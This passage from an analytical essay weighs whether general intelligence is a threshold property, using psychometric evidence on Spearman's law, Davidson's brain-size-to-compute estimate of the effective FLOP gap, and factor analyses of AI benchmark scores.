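The essay's author answered that general intelligence requires both Turing-completeness and a planning algorithm that can use whatever new concepts the system forms. The commenter replied that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of the world, already has this property, but that practical approximations to it have not brought matching gains in performance. The commenter attributed humans' lead over other animals to cumulative culture rather than to a new binary property.

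Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but expected the abilities behind it to rise smoothly. If the pass mark is 50, a pupil who improves from 49 to 50 goes from failing to passing but has hardly changed. Similarly, a system might become universal once its learned strategies are complex and general enough, without a jump in what it can do.

A smooth rise can still have an abrupt effect if the system's output feeds back into its own growth, as in a chain reaction. Suppose each new concept lets a system derive r further concepts on average. One concept then yields a total of 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, and 10 when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit when r reaches 1. The mutualism model behaves similarly when the links between abilities approach their critical strength. The essay's claim could therefore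 be roughly right even if no part of the system is binary, but only if something like r is close to 1. No one in the discussion offered a measurement of it.

If general intelligence were all or nothing, the size of the gap would still depend on how much paid work systems below the threshold could do. The essay argues that these systems lack truly transformative capabilities, but it also describes language models as containing modules for nearly every abstraction known to humans. Much paid work consists of applying known methods, so systems below the threshold might pass the 20 percent mark early, leaving a wide gap. The essay also cited language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that they weren't generally intelligent. AI has since made such breakthroughs, so either some systems have crossed the threshold or breakthroughs don't require crossing it.

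### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Premise 5 implies that at some level, a little more general ability brings unusually large gains. Spearman's work on people suggested that the gains shrink as ability rises. In 1927 he compared how strongly 12 tests correlated with each other in two groups of children. The average correlation was 0.47 among 78 normal children and 0.78 among 22 children of very low ability, according to *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009). Spearman concluded that abilities correlate less at higher levels of ability, a pattern psychologists now call his law of diminishing returns.

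His explanation used his picture of g as energy that supplies specialised engines. When energy is scarce, the shortage limits every engine. When it is plentiful, each engine's own capacity becomes the limit, and more energy helps less and less. A simple version makes each test score equal to a person's general resources or their skill at that test, whichever is lower. Suppose that someone's skills at three tests are 40, 60 and 80:

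| General resources | Scores on the three tests | Effect of 10 more units of general resources |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20, 20, 20 | All three scores rise by 10 |
| 50 | 40, 50, 50 | Two scores rise by 10 |
| 70 | 40, 60, 70 | One score rises by 10 |
| 90 | 40, 60, 80 | No score rises |

If AI works this way, premise 5 is most plausible while a shortage of general resources holds back many well-developed skills, as in process overlap theory. Once the shortage ends, further progress requires improving the skills one by one. Human minds may be less rigid than this. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) reports some evidence from 17,979 American children that specific abilities can make up for lower general intelligence.

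Most later studies found the pattern Spearman described. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), which reviewed 51 studies that met its methodological standards, with 264,300 participants, mostly supported the law for children and adults. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) found the pattern at all ages among 4,129 Germans who had taken Wechsler tests, with the largest effects in young adults.

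The size of the effect varies widely. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their scores on a verbal test. The first principal component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6 percent of the variance among low scorers and 36.2 percent among high scorers. Tucker-Drob describes a larger difference in an American sample, where a single factor accounted for 52 percent of the variance in the low-ability group and 29 percent in the high-ability group. The general factor was still substantial in both high-ability groups.

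The tests themselves may cause some of the decline. If able people answer nearly every question correctly, their scores barely differ, and the few remaining differences are mostly due to careless slips. Correlations then fall even if g matters as much as before. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the Law-of-Diminishing-Returns*, objected that studies supporting the law tended to use tests that distinguished poorly between able people, and to compare people of very low ability with everyone else. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, reports that when Fogarty and Stankov gave the abler group harder problems, the decline disappeared and that group even had higher correlations.

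Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearmanʹs law of diminishing returns*, showed that the traditional methods of testing the law can easily make it, or its reverse, appear by accident. Illness and low motivation can also create the same pattern. A child who feels ill will do badly on every test that day and may end up in the low-scoring group. If several children in that group are ill to different degrees, their scores on different tests will correlate for reasons unrelated to g. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, confirmed in simulations that such disturbances can produce the pattern, even by more modern criteria.

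Instead of dividing people into groups, Tucker-Drob used a model in which the relationship between g and each ability could strengthen or weaken gradually as g increased. The results still supported the law in a representative sample of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. However, *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) found that differences among British twins aged 7 to 10 were in the expected direction but mostly too small to be statistically significant. The pattern is probably real in many populations, but its cause is uncertain, so it is only modest evidence that general ability itself brings diminishing returns.

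Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in AI, using the results of a 2015 competition in which 23 programs played 49 video games they had not seen before. Each game had five levels, making 245 tasks. Fifty-eight percent of the correlations between tasks were positive, but the average correlation was only 0.106. Programs that did well on some games often did badly on others, although the competition was meant to encourage general ability.

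He then sorted the programs by overall performance and calculated the average correlation in overlapping groups, from the weakest to the strongest, but found no clear trend. To avoid the problem that Fogarty and Stankov had raised, he also gave stronger groups harder tasks. He measured difficulty by the programs' failure rate, because the games' official levels had almost no relationship with how often the programs won. The correlations now rose slightly with ability, but the trend was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes.

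Hernández-Orallo also ran 256 randomly generated programs in 256 very simple artificial worlds. The average correlation was practically zero, at 0.004. When he matched the difficulty of the worlds to the ability of the programs, the correlation rose very slightly among the more able programs.

Neither experiment showed diminishing returns. Hernández-Orallo suggested that AI might follow the opposite rule, a "universal law of augmenting returns", by which correlations grow stronger as systems become more able, provided the tasks are hard enough to distinguish them. He saw no reason why general ability in machines should saturate. But he acknowledged that two experiments with small effects couldn't establish such a law, and that the programs may have been too weak to reach saturation. If the law held, a new system that beat its rivals at one hard task would be more likely to beat them at others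 too. Even so, the tasks that none of them could do might require amounts of compute that differ by many orders of magnitude.

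## Turning IQ differences into training compute

Brain size might show how much computation separates easy tasks from hard ones, which correlations between test scores can't, because it is related to both IQ and the amount of computation a brain can do. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses this link to estimate the effective FLOP gap, following reasoning he took largely from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The result is about 2 orders of magnitude, compared with his overall best guess of 4.

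### The calculation

Davidson spent a few hours reading studies of brain volume and concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. He assumes that a brain's computing speed is proportional to its volume, and that making an AI model 10 percent larger helps it as much as a 10 percent larger brain helps a person.

A model that grows by 10 percent 24 times in a row becomes about ten times larger. At 4.5 IQ points per increase, it gains about 110 points.

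Davidson then converts model size into training compute using the Chinchilla scaling rule for language models. Under this rule, a model with twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) should be trained on twice as much data. Each piece of data also takes twice as much compute to process, so training takes four times as much compute. Training compute therefore grows with the square of model size, and a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much.

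Finally, Davidson judges intuitively that AI with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and AI with an IQ of 155 could do practically all of them. The difference is 110 points, which takes a tenfold larger model and therefore 2 orders of magnitude more training compute. In general,

gap = 2 × IQ points to cover / IQ points from a tenfold larger model

Davidson's estimate of the gap falls to 1 order of magnitude if training compute grows only in proportion to model size, or if the relevant range is IQ 70 to IQ 125. It falls to 0.5 if both are true. To be conservative, he did not adjust for a study of 94 human brains in which larger brains had fewer neurons per unit of volume. With that adjustment, a 10 percent increase in computing speed would correspond to a 13 percent increase in volume and add about 5.8 IQ points.

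He settled on about 1 order of magnitude for the calculation itself. He then raised his best guess from this evidence to 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, with 0.5 still plausible, because machines are much better at some tasks than others. Open Philanthropy's summary rounds the figures to 5 IQ points for each 10 percent increase and, "extrapolating heroically", 120 points for a tenfold increase.

### How strongly brain volume predicts IQ

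The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and that of brain volume among adults of the same sex is roughly 10 percent of the average. If IQ and brain volume have a correlation of r, a brain 10 percent larger therefore goes with about 15 × r more IQ points. Davidson's figure of 4.5 points corresponds to a correlation of 0.30.

The correlation of about 0.4 between brain volume and IQ that Tredoux cites is a little high. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest synthesis, combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It also repeated the analysis with many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. Most reasonable choices gave results in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. An early brain-scanning study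 had reported 0.51, but estimates fell as more research appeared, and selective reporting had probably inflated some of them.

Better intelligence tests tend to give higher correlations with brain volume, which is a point in Davidson's favour. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a re-analysis in which the correlation reached 0.39 in studies with the best tests, and reports its own estimate of 0.28 for the correlation between total brain volume and g. But *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, which combines several groups of adults, reports an association of only 0.18 between g and the total volume of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

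### How much of the correlation is causal

The calculation requires the effect on IQ of enlarging a brain while everything else stays the same. Good childhood nutrition could produce both a larger brain and a higher IQ, and the correlation between brain size and IQ would then overstate this effect. Comparing siblings removes many such influences, because siblings usually share parents, a home and a diet. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error. Earlier sibling studies had found no relationship, but they had fewer than 100 participants.

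Siblings still differ genetically, and a gene that enlarges the brain may also improve it in other ways. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, close to the 0.20 that de la Fuente and colleagues found for g. In *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, Lee and Morris (2025) argue that genetic studies support causal conclusions better than most observational research, partly because their results also hold within families. But even if a study shows that a stretch of DNA affects intelligence, the cause may not be a larger brain.

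Mendelian randomization is used to test whether brain size affects intelligence by treating inherited variants as a natural experiment. If it does, variants that enlarge the head should also raise test scores. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* (Qian, Gao and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern for head circumference in infancy. However, *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* found evidence of an effect in the other direction, from cognitive ability to the surface area of the cortex and the volume inside the skull. Genes that affect both size and ability by separate routes could produce either result.

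Brain volume may also be a poor proxy for the brain features that affect intelligence. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* describes evidence that the link between volume and intelligence is largely genetic and comes from the total surface area of the cortex, not its average thickness. Brain size probably has some causal effect, but the sibling figure of 0.18 is a more cautious starting point than 0.30.

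The following table shows how the gap changes if each correlation represents a purely causal effect and the distance to cover is still 110 IQ points:

| Correlation | IQ points from a 10 percent larger brain | Gap if compute grows with the square of model size | Gap if compute grows in proportion to model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 (Davidson) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.24 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
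| 0.18 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

Halving Davidson's effect to 2.25 points means a tenfold larger model would gain only about 54 points. Gaining 110 would then take a model about 100 times larger and 10,000 times as much training compute, which doubles the gap to 4 orders of magnitude. The calculation supports a narrow gap only if the effect of brain size is near the top of the plausible range or training compute grows more slowly than the square of model size.

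### Training a larger model

There is good reason to think the square is wrong here. The 4.5 points come from people with roughly equal amounts of experience, since someone with a larger brain doesn't get a longer childhood. Under the Chinchilla rule, however, a model ten times larger also learns from ten times as much data, which should improve it further. Using the square therefore includes the compute needed to train on the extra data but leaves out the improvement that data brings.

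A reviewer of Davidson's report made a similar objection in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Across species, animals with more neurons in the cortex seem to learn for longer. Cats have 250 million cortical neurons and take about two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Humans have 16.3 billion and take about eight months. Humans therefore have 65 times as many neurons but take only about 17 times as long, so even across species, learning time grows less than proportionally. The reviewer knew of no evidence for such a pattern within a species, and concluded that the estimate from human brains should be half as large.

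With this correction and the sibling correlation of 0.18, the gap is 1.7 orders of magnitude, close to Davidson's original 2 because the two corrections nearly cancel. But how to convert brain size into training compute remains uncertain. Davidson notes that extra size might help human learning more than it helps machine learning, or it might help less because people can't increase their experience to match.

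### Extrapolating to a tenfold larger brain

Healthy adult brains rarely differ in volume by more than a factor of two, so the data provide very little evidence about a brain ten times larger than average. Davidson assumes that each successive 10 percent increase in volume adds the same number of IQ points. Alternatively, each additional tenth of the original volume could add 4.5 points. For a brain 20 percent larger than average, the two rules predict gains of 8.6 and 9 points, a difference too small for existing studies to detect. For a brain ten times larger, they predict gains of about 110 and 405 points. Returns to size could also diminish faster than Davidson assumes, which would make the gain smaller than 110 points.

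Chimpanzees provide a rough check on Davidson's rule. Their brains are a third the size of ours, and the rule gives a human with a brain that small an IQ of 48, which is above the 45 at which he starts. Yet many people with an IQ near 45 can talk and do simple paid work, so brain size alone seems to miss much of the difference between the species.

Davidson recognised this when he made a separate estimate from animals. He supposed that better "software" gives human brains another threefold advantage, for a total difference of about tenfold. If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. He also considered rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many connections as human brains. He thought rats might be able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would imply a gap of 4 to 6 orders of magnitude.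 He found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, and his best guess from animals was about 3 orders of magnitude.

### What IQ 45 and IQ 155 represent

IQs of 45 and 155 are each 3.67 standard deviations from the average, so on a bell curve about one person in 8,000 scores 45 or lower and about one in 8,000 scores 155 or higher. Very low scores are more common in practice than this predicts, because some genetic conditions and injuries cause severe disability. A test publisher that sets its norms with 2,000 people will probably have nobody at either extreme, so it has to estimate what performance such scores represent.

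Equal steps in IQ also aren't necessarily equal steps in ability, because publishers score people by rank and then space the ranks to fit a bell curve. If weightlifting were scored this way, moving from 100 to 115 might require lifting 20 more kilograms, and moving from 140 to 155 might require 60 more. Similarly, 15 more IQ points could make many tasks doable in one part of the range and few in another.

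People at these two scores also differ much less in brain size than the calculation might suggest. With a correlation of 0.24, if the relationship holds at the extremes, people with an IQ of 155 have brains only about a fifth larger than people with an IQ of 45. Most of the difference in IQ has other causes, and the calculation estimates how much extra size would have the same effect as all those causes together. This is reasonable, since effective compute also counts better algorithms as additional computation, but we can't observe the answer directly in human brains.

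### Whether occupations have a minimum IQ

Even a perfect conversion from IQ to compute would need the right endpoints. Davidson's intuition about IQ 45 and IQ 155 would be easier to test if each kind of work required a minimum level of g.

*Army General Classification Test Scores for Civilian Occupations* (Harrell and Harrell, 1945) reports the scores of American servicemen by their previous jobs, on a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Accountants averaged 128 and ranged from 94 to 157. Truck drivers averaged 96 and ranged from 16 to 149. Some truck drivers therefore outscored most accountants, but no accountant scored close to the lowest truck drivers. The ranges differ partly because the sample included far more truck drivers. Still, later research also finds that scores vary less within prestigious occupations, as they would if those occupations had higher minimums.

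Such minimums may reflect an occupation's entry requirements more than the work itself. Accountants have to pass examinations, which exclude people who might have managed much of the job. Occupations are also mixtures of tasks. An accountant spends some time on routine data entry, so a high minimum for the occupation doesn't imply a high minimum for every task that Davidson would count.

Linda Gottfredson's *Why g Matters* (1997) gives the best-known argument that how much g helps depends on the work. It argues that jobs differ above all in complexity, which includes how often workers must learn something new, deal with unexpected problems or make judgements without clear rules. Higher g is useful almost everywhere but helps more as complexity rises. This fits Hunter and Hunter (1984), who estimated the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.38 for low-complexity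 jobs and 0.57 for the most complex.

Those estimates now look too high. Researchers can usually study only the people an employer has hired, who differ less from each other than applicants do, and this lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance. Earlier syntheses corrected for this and got an overall figure of 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the correction was too large for most studies, because the employees tested had not been hired on the basis of that test. Its revised figure was 0.31, below the 0.42 for structured interviews.

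Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that existing employees can still be much more alike than applicants, because employers select for education and other qualities that correlate with g. Leaving out the correction would then underestimate how much g matters. Sackett and colleagues defended their approach, and in 2024 they estimated the correlation at only 0.22 in studies from this century. The dispute is about how to reconstruct the full range of applicants, which the data often don't record.

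If IQ and job performance have a correlation of 0.51, a worker whose IQ is 15 points higher should perform about half a standard deviation better on average. If the correlation is 0.31, the difference is less than a third of a standard deviation. Under the lower estimates, knowledge, experience and motivation could explain more of the variation in performance, so IQ is a weaker guide to what an AI system needs for a job. The lower estimates don't show that jobs have no minimum IQ, because people far below a minimum are rarely hired and so rarely appear in the studies.

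For the 20 percent mark, Scott Alexander suggested in a 2023 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that even people of low intelligence can perhaps do 20 percent of jobs. Their brains and those of very able people differ by less than 1 order of magnitude in compute, so the gap would be very small. But he doubted that this was a good way to look at the problem, because AI could already write coherent, correctly spelled essays, which some of those people could not. Davidson also weights jobs by pay, and jobs open to people of low ability tend to pay less, so being able to do 20 percent of jobs could mean doing much less than 20 percent of the work by value.

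### Comparative advantage

Davidson considers the uneven strengths of machines "a very significant counterpoint" to the IQ calculation. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but a calculator can. Machines could therefore take over many tasks long before they match even a person of low ability at everything else. This would widen the gap between the 20 and 100 percent marks, because AI would reach the first earlier than its general level suggests, and the tasks at which machines are worst would delay the second.

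The reviewer pictures tasks on a graph, with the minimum IQ a person needs on one axis and the difficulty for machines relative to people on the other. The IQ calculation covers only the first axis. If covering the range of IQ takes 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, and tasks with the same IQ requirement differ by up to 3 orders of magnitude in their relative difficulty for machines, the easiest and hardest tasks could be 5 orders of magnitude apart. The reviewer therefore treats the IQ result as a lower bound on the gap, and possibly a very loose one.

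The IQ calculation gives a lower bound on the gap only if the tasks that demand a high IQ are not also the ones at which machines have the greatest advantage. Multiplication is hard for people and easy for machines, and Moravec's landscape has other examples, such as chess. If this pattern were strong enough across paid work, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines would partly cancel, and the gap could be smaller than the calculation implies.

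The reviewer applied the same idea to the comparison with chimpanzees. Larger primate brains might surpass humans at nearly everything at once, because they would share much of the human brain's design. AI has a different design and is likely to become useful in many fields before it surpasses people in all of them. As an exception, the reviewer allowed that AI might become so capable in some fields that it could work around its weaknesses in others, as human inventions make up for running more slowly than a cheetah.

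### Why the overall estimate is still about 4

Davidson gave the IQ evidence a weight of 3 on his scale of 1 to 5. These are his best guesses from the evidence that directly suggests a size for the gap:

| Evidence | Best guess in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Some jobs may need training on much longer tasks | more than 5 | 2 |
| AI performance in different domains | 5 | 4 |
| AI improvement within one domain | 5 | 3 |
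| Brain size in different animals | 3 | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 | 3 |

If the first figure is taken as 5 and the last, from the IQ evidence, as 2.5, the weighted average is 4.2 orders of magnitude. The average would be 4.6 without the IQ evidence, and 4.5 if that evidence pointed to 4 instead of 2.5. Even a large error in the effect of brain size would therefore change Davidson's overall estimate by less than half an order of magnitude. Like the IQ evidence, the barriers to automating only part of a job lower the estimate, though he gives no separate number for them.

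He used the IQ evidence mainly to argue against a gap well above 5 orders of magnitude, which seemed to him hard to reconcile with how IQ varies with brain size. He also doubted that the gap was below 2 orders of magnitude, given how AI improves with compute and AI's likely advantages on particular tasks.

The reviewer objected to averaging at all, because when several pieces of evidence each give only a minimum size for the gap, the highest minimum is the one that counts. By that rule, a minimum of 1 or 2 from human brains is no reason to lower an estimate that starts from the differences between domains, where Davidson's own minimum was 3.

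## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

According to premise 4, AI systems have a counterpart to the capacity behind g, and it grows with training. If so, systems that do well on one kind of test should tend to do well on others. Researchers test this by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with fixed scoring rules, as the mental tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate every pair of columns, and look for factors as psychologists do. Like g, the general factor of AI scores reflects only how the test-takers differ from one another.

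Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe the analogy with test-takers as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". The method works on any table of scores, but the scores may not show a positive manifold. Those of the video game programs that Hernández-Orallo studied, for instance, did not. Language models, which learn from text on almost every subject, have given very different results.

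### The first studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests. But Burnell and colleagues found that three factors described the scores better than one. Comprehension accounted for 33 percent of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) for 31 percent, and reasoning for 17 percent.

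The three factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling. As with Thurstone's primary abilities, these correlations allow for a general factor above the three. Spearman's calculation for three tests gives loadings of about 1.0 for comprehension, 0.5 for reasoning and 0.4 for language modelling, so a general factor would be nearly identical to comprehension. With only 29 models, 21 of them from three companies, these figures are very uncertain. The correlation of 0.22, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53.

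Larger models scored higher on all three factors. The correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Models given instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single quantity that grows with training could not produce both results, though the lower language modelling scores may only reflect that tuned models are less likely to continue a text as its original author would have.

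A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), found a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the public leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations of one another, so the main analysis used only 591. The results were similar with 1,599 or 2,415 models.

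Ilić and Gignac found that all the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, and a mathematics test had the highest loading, at 0.96. They had also expected four broad abilities like those in Carroll's hierarchy, but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

General factor scores correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. They rose steeply between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. Ilić and Gignac describe this as diminishing returns, which is true of each additional billion parameters. But model size increases 100-fold between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, and only eightfold between 10 and 80 billion. Since Davidson measures the effective FLOP gap in orders of magnitude, the flattening is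 weaker evidence of diminishing returns on his scale than on a linear one.

### Ability or achievement

Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai had proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean a positive manifold among AI scores rather than a human level of ability. By that definition, even a population of very weak models could have it. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless called their factor "artificial general ability", because none of their tests measured spatial ability and because the models might be showing achievement, meaning acquired expertise, rather than intelligence.

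Ilić and Gignac's case for achievement starts from the idea that a test of intelligence has to be new to the person taking it. Someone who has studied hundreds of similar problems may get full marks without being able to solve an unfamiliar one. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so few test questions are wholly unlike anything they have seen. Ilić and Gignac also cite the models' difficulty applying what they have learned to new situations, and their mistakes on problems that people of modest ability find easy.

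In 2011, after IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter challenge. Experts on human intelligence would write new tests, and a computer would have to take them without any data or algorithms that its makers had added for the purpose. Ilić and Gignac think that modern language models meet this standard to some extent, because developers know that they shouldn't train on benchmark questions. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. This affects premise 5, because a factor that reflects the ability to learn might carry over to jobs that no model has trained for, while one that reflects achievement might show only how much of the tested material each model had learned.

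### One factor or eight

Recent analyses seem to disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including specialised knowledge, reading long documents, numerical precision and graduate-level reasoning.

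Part of the disagreement comes from a choice that the correlations cannot settle. A map can use north–south and east–west lines or a grid turned by 45 degrees, and the towns stay where they are. Similarly, the same correlations can fit a general factor or several separate ones. Suppose that some benchmarks test language and others test mathematics. These two sets of loadings predict exactly the same correlations, 0.65 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.33 between benchmarks of different kinds:

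| | General factor | Language versus mathematics | Language factor | Mathematics factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

Both descriptions account for 65 percent of the variance. In the first (the two columns on the left), a general factor accounts for 49 percent and the contrast between language and mathematics accounts for 16 percent. In the second, each factor accounts for 32.5 percent.

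Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight factors were uncorrelated, as Thurstone did in his early work. This assumption spreads anything general across all eight, so finding eight factors isn't evidence against a general one. It does show that a single factor leaves out a good deal. In one of their examples, two models had quite different strengths despite almost identical ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. The eight factors stayed much the same when Maimon and colleagues removed 30 percent of the models at random.

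However, the plain average of all the task scores predicted which models people prefer overall at least as well as the skill scores did. Across 13 models, the plain average correlated at about 0.86 with the Arena ratings, compared with 0.73 for the average of the eight skill scores. A profile of skills may still explain why someone would choose one model over another for a particular job.

### Whether the factor is just model size

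If larger models are better at everything, the general factor might be little more than an indirect measure of size. Kearns (2025) argues for this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns used 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard and 19 sets of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, tracking objects as they change places, and detecting sarcasm.

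The average correlation between the sets was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated what was left over. The average fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Size therefore explained some of the positive manifold, but most of it remained.

In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the communal variance, the variance that all the factors together explain. Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its underlying abilities, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. This analysis found three factors instead of one dominant factor, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the communal variance. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was an illusion created by differences in size.

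But Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without including size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent of the variance. The switch from a straight line to a curve therefore split the dominant factor, and including size made almost no further difference. Size accounted for only about 47 percent of the variance in the original dominant factor.

Some of the rest may still come from the scale of training. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much data they trained on and how good their algorithms are, both of which affect effective compute. The figures show that the general factor reflects more than parameter count, but not that it is independent of effective compute. A close connection with effective compute would support premise 4, which holds that the machine counterpart of g grows with training.

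### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Other researchers take a single dimension as their starting point and use it to compare models. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for its general capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which at that stage combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score depends on how far its capability is above or below the difficulty. In its simplest form, ignoring lucky guesses, the relationship is:

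expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12 percent, one at 140 should score 50 percent, and one at 150 should score 88 percent. Models at 170 and 180 should both score over 99 percent, so this benchmark would hardly distinguish them. The method estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark if enough other models link their benchmarks.

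The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Unlike IQ, the index places models from different years on one scale with no upper limit. A highly specialised model can score low on the index despite excelling in its own field.

Epoch AI concedes that a single number is an over-simplification. Its method assumes one dimension, so the index can't show that there is only one. Correlations between benchmarks are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores, for 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics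 therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

Every pair of these benchmarks had at least five models in common, but some pairs had few more than that. With only five models, a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. The median correlation across all the pairs is much more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

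Benchmark scores also have some structure beyond the first dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller pattern that remains after general capability is removed. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single number with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests. The four numbers predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than one did.

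That comparison included human scores, which may account for much of the improvement. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. This is a problem for the linear model of intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise, but a single scale might still work well for comparing AI models with one another.

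In the Policy Lab's model, as in Thomson's, strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another. A version in which a benchmark needs every skill at once, as in process overlap theory, did not produce a stable answer. Scores existed for only 6 percent of possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so this failure is weak evidence about which theory is right.

### The rise and fall of the general factor

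Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed as AI has developed. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. The resulting table is only 42 percent full, mainly because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped reporting the older ones. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive and averaged 0.82.

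His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first principal component accounts for 90 percent of the variance.

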